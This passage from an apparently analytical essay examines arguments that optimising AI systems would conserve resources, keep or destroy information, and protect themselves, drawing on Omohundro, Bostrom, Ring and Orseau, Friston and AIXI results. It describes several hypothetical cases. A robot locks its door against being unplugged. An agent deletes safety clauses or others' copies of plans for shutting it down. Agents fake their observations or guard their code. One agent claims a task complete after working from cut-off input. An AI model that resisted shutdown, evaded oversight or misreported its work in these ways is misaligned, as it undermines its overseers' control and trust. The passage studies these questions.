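So efficiency also appeared where designers had not rewarded it. But where answers became shorter, training had favoured short answers in some way, and none of these experiments shows a model saving tokens because it had a better use for them. The models usually had no other use for saved tokens, because those saved on one question could not be used on the next. The wasted tokens are therefore weak evidence against Omohundro's argument, which applies only where waste interferes with the system's goal.

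### Agents with a budget

An *agent*, here a language model that uses tools to work through a task, may have a fixed budget, and wasting it can make the agent fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to estimate at each step how much more of their budget they would need, and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. Stopping early would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed attempts. Further training made agents better at stopping and giving warnings.

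Agents can also use far too little of their budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent 5 million tokens to turn its abilities into something efficient that could do the same work at scale. Many ran out of tokens, but one agent opened its input file and received only part of it, with a warning that the output had been cut off. It then produced 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

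*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether agents invest sensibly in reusable tools. An agent faces 60 tasks of eight types, in an order it can't predict, and can build at most three tools. Each tool handles every later task of its type. Three types are common and five are rare, so the agent does best to wait until a type appears a second time before building a tool for it. In task sequences of this kind, this strategy earns 43.0 points on average, compared with 34.6 for building at a type's first appearance.

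Wang and Xu gave four models the same choice in two forms. When choosing which colours of ball to collect, the models made only 4–28% of their choices the first time they saw a colour. When they had to write working scripts for mathematics problems, they wrote 88–100% of them at first sight.

The agents did not know that some types were much more common than others. Without that knowledge, waiting earns 37.0 points and building at once earns 36.7, so building at once was hardly a mistake. It is more surprising that the same models waited with the balls but not with the scripts. Both OpenAI models also ran with reasoning switched off. Wang and Xu also trained a smaller model to wait, which lowered its rate of choosing at first sight from 74% to 6%. The trained model still waited when coins or arrows replaced the balls, but the training made no clear difference with mathematics problems.

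Wang and Xu suspect that the cause lies in how developers train models to write code. The training problems are usually unrelated and rewarded separately, so a tool built for one problem is of no use on the next. Many improvements would take more effort to make than they would save on a single problem. Wang and Xu did not test this explanation, and the leading companies do not publish their exact training methods.

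## Why an optimiser would keep some information and discard the rest

An efficient system has to divide its memory between competing uses. The chess robot can use memory to store past games or to search more positions, but it can't use the same space for both. Information helps with almost any task, but the arguments support preserving it only when an advanced AI expects to use it, and they sometimes support destroying the rest.

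### The case for preservation

Omohundro expects the chess robot to protect its data for the same reason it protects its power supply. It would store the data redundantly and add error-detecting bits, which reveal when other bits have changed. Damage usually happens in one place, so the robot would also spread its information over several locations. It would defend itself against intruders and people who try to deceive it.

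An optimiser would copy useful data only while each new copy raised expected utility. Suppose some data is worth 100 units of utility, storing each copy uses up 2 units, and each storage site has an independent 10% chance of destruction. One copy gives an expected 90 − 2 = 88 units. With two copies, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%, and the result is 99 − 4 = 95. A third copy would lower it to 99.9 − 6 = 93.9, so the system should keep two. The sites have to be far apart for their risks to be independent, because one fire could destroy two copies in the same building.

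Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. In his 2007 talk, he expected systems to copy it and lock the copies in safe places. A chess robot would play worse if it lost its game records, but it might stop trying to play at all if its utility function were damaged. A system might also copy itself as a whole, though each copy would usually still protect itself because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

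Systems would also look for new information, which Omohundro says they could get by trading, spying, breaking in or using better sensors. The general reason, according to Bostrom, is that better-informed agents tend to make better decisions.

### What a piece of information is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information rather than without it:

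VOI = E[max EU(a | x)] − max EU(a)

Here *x* is what the agent might learn, and "max" means that the agent takes the best available action *a*. The first term is the expected utility of choosing after learning *x*, averaged over the possible values of *x*. The second is the expected utility of choosing without learning *x*.

The robot that locked its door faced a 50% chance that the visitor in the corridor would unplug it. Carrying on was worth 500 games, and locking the door was worth 855. Suppose a locked door stops nine out of ten people who come to unplug the robot, which is consistent with the earlier figures. If a camera could show the robot why the visitor had come, it would carry on when the visitor was harmless and win 1,000 games. Otherwise it would lock the door and win an expected 0.9 × 900 = 810 games. With the camera, it would therefore expect to win 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 810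 = 905 games, so the information is worth 905 − 855 = 50 games. If looking at the camera took enough time to win 60 games, the robot would do better not to look.

Now suppose the robot could lock the door instantly, without losing any games. It would then lock it whoever was coming. Knowing the visitor's purpose wouldn't change that decision, so the information would be of no use to the robot, even though it concerns whether the robot is about to be shut down.

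In this ideal model the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway. Ignoring the information gives the second term in the formula, and choosing the best action for each *x* does at least as well.

Bostrom points out that the model relies on assumptions that often fail. It treats knowledge as neither good nor bad in itself, but an agent might have a final goal of remaining ignorant of something. It also assumes that other agents can't see what the agent knows. If thieves can tell which guards know the combination of a safe, a guard may be safer not knowing it. The cost of getting the information must also be subtracted from its value, as in the camera example.

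### The memory rule

In his 2007 talk, Omohundro applied the resource balance principle to memory. He said that a rational system keeps a memory only to help it make better decisions later. If the system has met a tiger and learned something that could save its life, it should give that memory all the space it needs. It should compress less important memories, combine even less important ones into a general model, and forget those that are hardly useful.

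In the simplest case, the system should keep a record if

p × g > c

where *p* is the probability that it will use the record, *g* is the gain if it does, and *c* is the cost of storage. The cost includes whatever else the system could have done with the space. The gain depends on what the system already knows, so the thousandth game against the same opponent may be worth very little even if the first was valuable.

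Omohundro's intermediate options complicate the choice a little. Suppose a full record uses 4 games' worth of the chess robot's memory. A summary uses 1 and preserves 70% of the gain, while merging the record into general statistics uses 0.1 and preserves 10%. The table gives the expected net gain, in games, for four invented records.

| Record | Chance of use | Gain if used | Full | Summary | Merged | Best choice |
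|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How someone once nearly unplugged it | 2% | 1,000 | 16 | 13 | 1.9 | Keep in full |
| A strong rival's openings | 50% | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | Compress |
| A game against a beginner | 60% | 2 | −2.8 | −0.16 | 0.02 | Merge |
| The layout of a hall it may revisit | 5% | 10 | −3.5 | −0.65 | −0.05 | Forget |

The robot keeps in full the record it is least likely to use, because a record's expected value is the chance of using it multiplied by the gain from using it. If all storage became ten times cheaper, the robot would also keep a summary of the hall's layout.

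Deleting a record may be impossible to undo, which can justify keeping it for a while even when storing it permanently wouldn't be worthwhile. Suppose the robot could hold the full layout until the organisers announced the next venue, at a penalty of 0.1. There is a 5% chance that they will choose the hall, in which case the robot would incur the full storage penalty of 4 and gain 10. Waiting has an expected gain of 0.05 × (10 − 4) = 0.3, which is more than the 0.1 penalty. An optimiser that is unsure what it will need therefore has some reason to postpone deletion, but only because the information might be useful.

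### When an agent does better with less

Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of an animal that no longer needs its knowledge. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently. It then has less need to process information, so it digests part of its own brain. A machine with reliable expert advisers might likewise need little knowledge of its own, as long as it could keep asking them.

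The same reasoning can apply to the utility function, although Omohundro thinks systems will usually guard it closely. According to Bostrom, an agent has reason to discard part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. Suppose the robot's utility function includes a long clause about how to score chess on a three-dimensional board. The clause has a one-in-a-million chance of ever mattering, and if it did, the robot would lose the equivalent of 1,000 games by not having it. The expected loss from deleting it is 0.001 games. If the clause takes up memory worth 0.01 games, the robot should delete it.

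This could be a problem for a safeguard against something rare. If the penalty for a forbidden act is small, an agent might delete the clause that contains it to save memory. But a clause against robbing banks may seem never to come into play because it stops the agent from robbing them. To assess the risk correctly, the agent has to estimate how likely it would be to rob a bank without the clause, and judge the loss by its present utility function, which still counts the robbery as bad.

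Omohundro also describes how a system could defend itself by destroying information. A weak system could store its free energy in a scrambled form that only it had the key to unscramble. If a stronger system took over, the weaker one could destroy the key and make the energy useless. This possibility would give the stronger system a reason to trade instead, but only if it knew about the arrangement beforehand and believed that the weaker system would carry it out.

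### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Physics appears to offer a separate argument for preservation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. According to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, erasing one bit releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, where

Q ≥ kT ln 2

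and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A box that holds a single gas molecule, with a partition down the middle, can show where the figure comes from. The molecule represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. To set the memory to 0 without checking what it holds, someone removes the partition, so the molecule can move through the whole box, and then slowly pushes it into the left half with a piston. Halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work, which passes into the surroundings as heat. The molecule ends up on the left whichever side it started on, so nobody can tell from the box whether it used to represent 0 or 1.

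This minimum release of heat applies to operations whose inputs can't be recovered from their outputs. A logic gate that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 is an example, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs. Other gates lose no information, such as one that leaves its first input unchanged and flips the second whenever the first is 1. Applying that gate twice restores the original pair. *Reversible computing* uses only operations that lose no information. A reversible machine can save every intermediate result, copy the final answer into blank memory, and then run the calculation backwards to clear its workspace. In principle it can do this with arbitrarily little heat if it works slowly enough, although resetting memory for new uses still releases heat.

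Omohundro mentions reversible computing as one way for efficient systems to use little free energy. So an optimiser might avoid erasing bits to save energy, but this would not amount to a wish to preserve information.

At Landauer's minimum, erasing a terabyte takes only about 23 billionths of a joule. One joule, roughly enough to lift an apple by a metre, could erase more than 40 million terabytes. Real computers use far more energy than the minimum, but estimates differ. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say a billion times more, while the physicists Jordan and Manikandan (2019), in *Some Like It Hot*, say about a thousand times for silicon devices. Even at a billion times the minimum, erasing the terabyte would take 23 joules. A disk drive that draws 5 watts uses that much in under five seconds, so keeping useless data can easily take more energy than erasing it.

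Landauer's minimum also doesn't depend on what the bits mean. Erasing a terabyte of random noise takes at least as much energy as erasing a terabyte of history books. A reversible computer can avoid the energy needed to erase its intermediate results by running its calculation backwards, but it doesn't keep those results. It could recompute them only if it still had the input and some reason to do so.

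### Norton's objection and the replies

The philosopher of science John Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, denies that information and thermodynamics have any deep connection. The dispute is partly about *entropy*, which in physics measures how many microscopic arrangements are open to a system. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. Information theory has a quantity of the same name with nearly the same formula. For a memory that holds 0 with probability p₀ and 1 with probability p₁, the formula gives

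S = −k(p₀ ln p₀ + p₁ ln p₁)

In *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, Norton (2026) uses the molecule in the box to argue that the probabilities mean different things in the two fields. When the box has no partition, the probability that the molecule is on the left reflects how much time it spends there. When the box serves as a memory, the molecule has to stay on one side, and the probability only describes someone's ignorance of which side it is on.

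If a memory is 90% likely to hold 0, the formula gives about 0.33k of entropy. But Norton observes that the erasure procedures in the literature always create k ln 2, or about 0.69k, when the two memory states have equal entropy. He thinks this is because they all begin by letting the molecule move freely, as removing the partition does. That step creates the entropy regardless of what anyone believed about the memory.

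Norton has another objection, which he considers more serious. Devices as small as molecules jitter with heat, and this can undo any step they take. Making a step 20 times more likely to finish than to slip back requires creating k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k. This is more than four times the k ln 2 that Landauer's principle assigns to erasing a bit, and he says that every step must create entropy in this way, whether or not it erases anything. If he is right, reversible computing can't avoid producing heat even in principle.

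Many physicists and philosophers reject this. Bub's *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation* defends the usual view that destroying information must produce some minimum amount of entropy, but acquiring it need not. Jordan and Manikandan, replying to an earlier essay by Norton, say that Landauer's principle is easy to derive and agrees with experiments. Norton had suggested that one could erase a memory just by moving the molecule to the left half, without letting it wander first. Jordan and Manikandan answer that this requires knowing where the molecule is, so the information would still exist in the memory of whoever moved it. Norton replies that this is speculation about how all erasing devices must work, based on how present computers happen to operate.

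The most careful answer on fluctuations comes from Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*. He proves a version of Landauer's principle about averages, which allows the heat released in any single run to vary widely. If one procedure resets both a 0 and a 1 to the same state, the dissipation in the two cases, δ₀ and δ₁, must satisfy

e^(−δ₀/k) + e^(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1

Dissipation here means creating entropy that no later process could recover. A procedure that dissipates only 0.1k when it resets a 0 must dissipate at least 2.35k when it resets a 1. For any reset procedure, the average over the two cases is at least k ln 2.

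Myrvold accepts that his result would put no limit on the extra dissipation from erasure if every molecular process dissipated as much as Norton says. But he argues that processes can come arbitrarily close to reversible if they run slowly enough, even with large fluctuations. In his proof, he takes the forces that drive the process as given and leaves out the devices that produce them. Norton counts those devices as thermal systems too, which must be driven against their own fluctuations. So part of the disagreement is about which sources of dissipation to include, and Myrvold's proof doesn't settle that.

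The outcome matters for the future of computing, but neither result would make the physical argument for preservation succeed. If Myrvold is right, erasing information necessarily uses a small amount of energy, which an optimiser can weigh against the resources needed for storage. If Norton is right, copying or moving a bit at molecular scale also takes a lot of energy, so an optimiser trying to save energy would have even less reason to treat erasure as special.

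### Whose information the system keeps

In the memory rule, gain means gain for the system's own goal, so a record's value to anyone else matters only if it affects that goal. A machine that makes paperclips might study a national archive closely while it still had to negotiate with people, because the archive would help it predict their behaviour. Once it no longer depended on them, the archive would be worth much less to it. Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental values to keep a powerful system safe, since a system that cooperates only because cooperation is useful may stop when its situation changes. A system that protects archives only because it uses them may likewise stop protecting them.

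An optimiser might benefit from destroying some human records. Plans that show how to cut off its power might be useful to it, but it could keep a copy and delete everyone else's. The value-of-information formula covers only the optimiser's own decisions, so it leaves out the possibility that other people could use the information to stop it.

Perhaps the best reason to expect human records to survive is that an advanced system could store them using very few resources and couldn't rule out needing them later. This is plausible for books and films, which take up little space, but it gives living things much weaker protection. A machine studying a frog's chemistry might keep its genome and some measurements without keeping the pond, and recordings of a language don't require anyone to go on speaking it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe, the agent burned or rewrote the bits in the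 people's region because it had a better use for them. It could have recorded the original pattern first, but that would not have helped the people who lived there.

None of this applies to a system whose final goal is to preserve information. Designers could also give human records some weight in a system's utility function, but they would have to specify what counts as preserving them. If the function counted only stored bits, the system could scan a library and demolish the building without losing anything the function counts.

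## Systems whose objective is prediction, knowledge or a physical principle

A machine that keeps information only because it expects to use it may stop keeping it when its plans change. Some researchers have instead described systems whose goal is a general principle, so that they predict, learn or keep their options open as an end in itself. Someone still has to supply part of the goal in each of these proposals, even though they seem to remove the need for anyone to choose the AI's aims.

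### Four agents and a box that fakes the evidence

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared four ideal agents. All four are variants of AIXI that learn and plan in the same way, but they get utility for different things:

- The *reward-seeking* agent gets utility equal to the reward signal in each observation.
- The *goal-seeking* agent gets utility once, when its observations meet the goal, and each step of delay halves the amount.
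- The *prediction-seeking* agent gets utility each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The *knowledge-seeking* agent gets utility for ruling out possible environments. Its utility is −ρ, where ρ is the total prior probability of all the environments that still fit what it has observed. If an observation cuts that total from 0.4 to 0.1, utility rises from −0.4 to −0.1.

Ring and Orseau then gave each agent a *delusion box*, meaning any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them. A crude example is a picture that a robot tapes over its own camera.

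The reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1, at the latest once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − *r*) to the box existing, where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box. If it expects 0.5, the threshold is about 67%. The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence if faking success is quicker than achieving it. If the goal would take 10 steps to reach in the world and one step to fake, a probability of just over 1 in 512 is enough. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce something perfectly predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, because it might mispredict real observations.

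Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the delusion box. Faked observations fit every environment that contains such a box, so they can't help the agent learn which of those environments it is in.

In a second set of arguments, the environment can also rewrite the agents' code. For comparison, Ring and Orseau added a *survival agent*, which gets utility only while its original code remains intact. In a simplified case, the best policy for the reward-seeking agent is the same as the survival agent's. The box supplies maximum reward for as long as the agent can operate it, so the agent can lose reward only by losing that ability.

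The prediction-seeking agent has a similar reason to protect its code, but doing so is harder because it must block out its real observations to keep its predictions perfect, which leaves it blind to threats. Before using the box, the goal-seeking agent might seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or it might pursue its goal in the real world instead. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, so that it can keep choosing informative actions. But staying intact brings it no utility unless it also learns something, so it doesn't turn into a survival agent.

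Self-protection therefore appears in all four agents, although none of their utility functions mentions it. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited as an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one that behaves as its designers intended. Their arguments are mostly informal, and nobody could build the agents. The conclusion also covers only self-deception, and an agent that never deceives itself could still do terrible things to gain knowledge.

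### What counts as knowledge

Knowledge is attractive as a goal partly because designers don't have to invent a reward. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen which environments the agent considers possible and how likely each is at the start. Those are substantial choices, and designers must also decide how to measure knowledge.

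An *entropy-seeking* agent looks for observations it can't predict. An *information-seeking* agent looks for observations that change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Its information gain is the entropy (uncertainty) of its beliefs before the observation minus their entropy afterwards.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that a lamp in the next room is always on and a 10% chance that it is always off. It can either look at the lamp or watch someone toss a fair coin. The coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the lamp only about 0.47 bits, so the entropy-seeking agent watches the coin. It keeps watching forever, because every toss is equally unpredictable. The information-seeking agent already knows that the coin is fair, so the tosses teach it nothing about its environment. It looks at the lamp instead, expecting to gain about 0.47 bits, and after one look it has nothing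 more to learn there.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) attributes the entropy-seeking agent's poor performance in environments that involve chance to this distraction by noise. Ring and Orseau's agent is also entropy-seeking, but every environment it considers is a deterministic program, so each surprise rules out at least one of them.

Both kinds of agent explore more thoroughly than ordinary reward-seekers. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, they don't have to balance exploring against exploiting what they have found. For the same reason, they have no use for their discoveries except to make more. An information-seeking agent that found a cure for a disease would have no reason to share it unless it expected to learn something from the result.

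### Whether a curious AI would preserve people

Elon Musk has helped to spread a popular argument that a curious or truth-seeking AI would preserve humanity because people are interesting. The argument could mean that any sufficiently intelligent AI will become curious, or that designers should build a curious one.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the first idea. They say an AI can investigate without delighting in it, by estimating the value of the information. They accept that an AI that never investigated anything new would miss important facts, and that missing one might even kill it.

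One objection is that curiosity also leads people to discoveries whose value they couldn't have estimated, as when someone digs in an odd-looking patch of soil for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could learn from such cases that investigating oddities is sometimes worthwhile. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, but investigating discoloured soil only when that takes little effort. Such a policy might work better than human curiosity, which often leaves students bored by the mathematics of lightning, though the mathematics is far more useful than stories about Thor.

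They also think an AI without curiosity would have no reason to add it, because enjoying discovery would take resources away from its existing goals. They compare adding curiosity to taking a pill that makes people love opening car doors, which wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries.

This is a strong reply to the idea that intelligence guarantees curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares are less convincing when they add that an AI which started out curious might well replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. That makes sense if curiosity was only a habit that served the AI's other goals, but an AI with discovery as a final goal would have the usual reason to protect it. They allow that language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their final goals, as people did.

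Their argument therefore doesn't rule out building a curious AI on purpose. If designers succeeded in making an information-seeking agent, people would interest it at first, because human behaviour is complicated and hard to predict. But it would compare what it could still learn from people with what it could learn by using the same land and energy differently. If studying a city yielded 10 units of information in the first year and half as much in each later year, while a telescope that needed the city's electricity yielded 2 units every year, the agent would learn more by switching the power to the telescope in the fourth year. A supporter of the argument could fairly object that people keep inventing things, so there would always be more to learn from them. But the agent would have reason to leave the city its power only if studying it continued to yield more than the telescope.

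Being interesting also doesn't protect anyone from experiments. Linguists could learn a great deal by raising children who never hear any language, but they refrain because they care about what would happen to the children. A pure information-seeker would lack this reason. If designers gave it one, the children's protection would come from that additional goal rather than from the agent's curiosity.

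### Free energy and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* applies prediction much more widely. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) summarises it as the idea that the brain seeks to minimise surprise. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln p(o), where p(o) is its probability under the agent's model of the world, so less probable observations are more surprising. An agent usually can't calculate this directly. It can instead minimise *variational free energy*, which is never lower than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula as

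F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here *s* is the hidden cause of the observation, q(s) is what the agent currently believes about that cause, and p(s | o) is what it would believe if it reasoned perfectly. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much these two beliefs differ and is zero when they match. Variational free energy is a statistical quantity, unlike the thermodynamic free energy that Omohundro expects systems not to waste.

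Suppose an animal thinks there is a 50% chance that food is near. It expects to smell food with probability 0.8 if food is near and 0.2 if it isn't, so the overall probability of the smell is 0.5. The animal then smells food, which makes the correct estimate 80%. If it still thinks the chance is 50%, the divergence from the correct estimate is 0.22 and the surprise is 0.69, so free energy is about 0.92. If it raises its estimate to 80%, the divergence is zero and free energy falls to 0.69. The animal can reduce free energy further only by changing its model or acting to get observations that its model makes more probable.

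If animals want to avoid surprise, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and never leave. Friston, Thornton and Clark's *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) discusses this problem.

Defenders of the principle reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that agents have prior beliefs, some innate and some learned, about the states they will be in. Most agents would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not. Prolonged darkness would have a surprise of 4.6 for a person whose model gave it a probability of 0.01, but only 0.1 for a bat whose model gave it a probability of 0.9.

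This solves the problem, but only by letting the prior beliefs do the work of preferences. Designers could build a paperclip maker in the same way, by giving it a fixed prior belief that it will see shelves full of paperclips. Every empty shelf would then surprise it, and it could reduce the surprise by filling the shelf. In fact, we can turn any utility function over a finite set of observations into prior beliefs by setting

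p(o) = e^U(o) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of *o* is then ln Z − U(o), so an agent that chooses actions to minimise expected surprise also maximises expected utility. The full theory has further terms that reward gathering information, but an agent's preferences still have to come from somewhere. Shah made a similar point about expected utility, which can describe even a creature that only twitches.

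Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the dark room problem by pointing to a wider range of human behaviour, such as dancing, riding rollercoasters and giving to charity. It isn't clear that these activities all reduce prediction error, even over the long term. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that minimising prediction error over the long term already favours curious actions that lead out of dark rooms. This explains some exploration, but giving to charity doesn't look much like exploration.

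Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark gave a broader answer in *Controlled Optimism*. Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* describes it as the view that agents optimistically predict full stomachs and stable blood sugar, and act to make these predictions come true. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, some of these predictions are innate, while others come from habit, parents and peers. This plausibly explains where people get their goals. An AI wouldn't inherit the innate predictions, so its designers or its training would have to supply whatever took their place.

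### Keeping options open as an end

Two other proposals reward an agent for the range of futures open to it. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed *empowerment*, which Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, explains as the mutual information between an agent's actions *A* and the states *S* that result:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the agent's uncertainty about the resulting state before it chooses an action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it has chosen. An agent has high empowerment when it can bring about many different states and control which one results.

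For example, a robot might be in a hall with four doors, each of which always leads to a different room. If the robot is equally likely to choose any door, H(S) is 2 bits and H(S | A) is zero, so its empowerment is 2 bits. With two such doors, its empowerment would be 1 bit. If each of the four doors instead led to one of the four rooms at random, both terms would be 2 bits and the robot's empowerment would be zero, because its choice of door would not affect which room it reached. A robot that is switched off also has an empowerment of zero, so a robot that maximised empowerment would have reason to stay on.

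Kiefer describes a related framework, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer's *causal entropic forces*, as modelling intelligent behaviour by maximising the entropy of possible future paths, given the starting conditions. Suppose a counter on a row of five squares can move one square left or right or stay where it is at each step, but can't leave the row. Over two steps there are 5 possible paths from either end, 8 from the squares next to the ends, and 9 from the middle. If all paths are equally likely, entropy increases with their number, so a force towards higher entropy pushes the counter to the middle, although nobody specified the middle as its goal.

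However, someone specified the possible moves and how far ahead to count. Over a single step there are 3 paths from each of the three inner squares, so the force does not favour the middle one. If the middle square switches the counter off, only one path leads from there. Over two steps, 6 paths lead from each neighbouring square, so the force pushes the counter to a neighbour and keeps it off the middle, which makes it look as though the counter were trying to survive.

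In both proposals, the agent seeks something like the power that Turner and colleagues studied, but having options is its final goal rather than a means to one. An agent that valued only its options would stop once every available move led to a state with fewer of them, so designers would have to add another goal to get useful work from it. Kiefer notes that one version of active inference, the part of Friston's theory that deals with action, can be seen as empowerment with preferred states added.

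### Entropy and intelligence as physical processes

Kiefer proposes that maximising entropy under constraints motivates living things. His simplest example is a fire. A person arranges the kindling and logs, but once lit, the fire gets its energy from within and spreads by itself. An animal's constraints include its body, its knowledge and its specific goals, and the tendency towards entropy drives it to move, explore and sometimes change those goals.

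He thinks AI systems on ordinary digital computers can't have motives of this kind, because the hardware suppresses random fluctuations to run a fixed program. He compares such a system to a sign made of flaming letters, in which the fire has no interest in the message. A genuine agent would need hardware whose physical fluctuations were also its uncertainty about the world. He suggests that variational and thermodynamic free energy could then be the same quantity in different units.

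Kiefer argues that only agents of this kind could be "deeply" aligned with people, meaning that they would have values at all and could therefore share human ones. He also expects them to be curious and generally not to seek reward by short-sighted tricks. But the tendency towards entropy doesn't determine an agent's specific values, which Kiefer counts among the constraints, and he acknowledges that on his account plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. Nor does the motivation he describes always prevent short-sighted tricks, since people have it and still become addicted to drugs.

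Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a ratio:

χ = W / I

*W* is the work a system does towards its goal, and *I* is the amount of information it irreversibly processes in doing so, which requires a minimum amount of energy of the kind Landauer described. The theory represents the goal by a function *G*, which decreases as the system and its surroundings get closer to the goal. Fagan takes *G* as given. It could be low when a library is full of books or when the library is empty, and χ would measure how efficiently a system filled or emptied the shelves.

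A system with a goal also needn't try to maximise χ. Suppose one plan does 100 units of work and irreversibly processes 10 units of information, giving a χ of 10, while another does 1,000 units of work and processes 200, giving a χ of 5. A system whose goal is to maximise total work would choose the second. Fagan recognises that a system of modest intelligence could still do a great deal by processing huge amounts of information, and he proposes separate limits on total work and processing as safety constraints.

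Preserving information matters in this theory because a system that loses something useful has to work it out again. Fagan defines a second ratio, called *consciousness*, as goal-directed work divided by the amount of information the system preserves. Preserving information that doesn't help with the goal lowers this ratio. The theory, like the memory rule, therefore doesn't support the idea that an intelligent system would preserve information for its own sake.

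Fagan also conjectures that intelligent systems tend to preserve their own internal structure, even without a wish to survive. Systems that damage this structure have to keep rebuilding it, so they can't stay highly intelligent for long. He leaves testing this conjecture to future work. Even if it is right, it may mainly describe which systems last. A machine with an hour's work to do could use up its own memory and still finish the job, and nothing in the conjecture implies that it would have a reason to care what happens after that hour.

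### Laws that every system obeys

Fagan compares intelligent behaviour to the path of a projectile, which follows a parabola because of physical laws and constraints, not by choice. A guided missile obeys the same laws, but predicting where it will land also requires knowing its target. Similarly, total entropy increases whether a library burns down or firefighters save it, so the second law of thermodynamics allows both outcomes and is not a reason to prefer either.

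A system can fail to achieve a goal, and may have to change its behaviour to succeed, but it obeys the laws of physics whatever it does. If every physical system tends towards higher entropy, that is true both of an AI that protects people and of one that kills them. The tendency becomes a goal only if the AI represents entropy in some way and chooses actions according to how much they would increase it. Very few systems do that, and someone would have to build or train one to do it.

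Supporters of the free energy principle mostly accept this distinction. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle almost tautological and says that it describes things defined in a particular way. Researchers get a falsifiable theory only when they commit to a specific model of what an agent expects. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) compares the principle to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws in physics but doesn't reveal which symmetries a given system has. In its most general form, the free energy principle makes no specific predictions about a system's behaviour.

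Critics have also questioned how widely the principle applies. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) examines which systems meet the principle's mathematical assumptions. This matters because a principle can be true by definition and still describe few real things. But even if every animal and every AI met the assumptions, predicting their behaviour would still require knowing what each one expects, because a person could minimise free energy by leaving the dark room and a bat by staying in it.

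## Design choices that create or remove a drive

Details of an artificial agent's design, such as its expectations about the world, can determine whether it protects itself, guards its goals or lets someone turn it off. In several formal models, researchers have removed or even reversed a tendency that Omohundro expected in almost every system by changing one feature of the agent, without making it less intelligent. Most of these changes remove one of the conditions for resisting shutdown, such as that staying on must help the agent achieve its goal. Whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep such a change depends on its design.

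### What death is worth to AIXI

AIXI assigns probabilities to what it might observe next, and these can add up to less than 1. This happens because AIXI treats every program as a possible environment, and some programs stop producing output. No general method can identify all of these programs in advance. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where dying means making no more observations and taking no more actions. Under this interpretation, if the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent estimates a 3% chance of dying at the next step. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also presents this as an interpretation, and it isn't part of AIXI's definition.

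Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI treats death exactly like a state it can never leave, with a reward of 0 forever. Nobody has to choose the 0, because the formula adds up rewards and there are none to add after death.

If an agent's reward after death is 0, whether it avoids death depends on its rewards while alive. Suppose each step's reward counts 90% as much as the previous step's. With an average reward of 0.5, staying alive is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, so the agent avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward it receives while alive, the average becomes −0.5 and staying alive is worth −5, so the agent prefers death.

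Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises reward over an unlimited time, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it lowers the value of life but leaves the value of death at 0. If the designers added an explicit death state and subtracted 1 from its reward as well, death would be worth −10, and the agent would again prefer life by 5.

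Martin and colleagues prove that a version of AIXI that already knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death if no reward is negative, and seeks it if every reward is negative.

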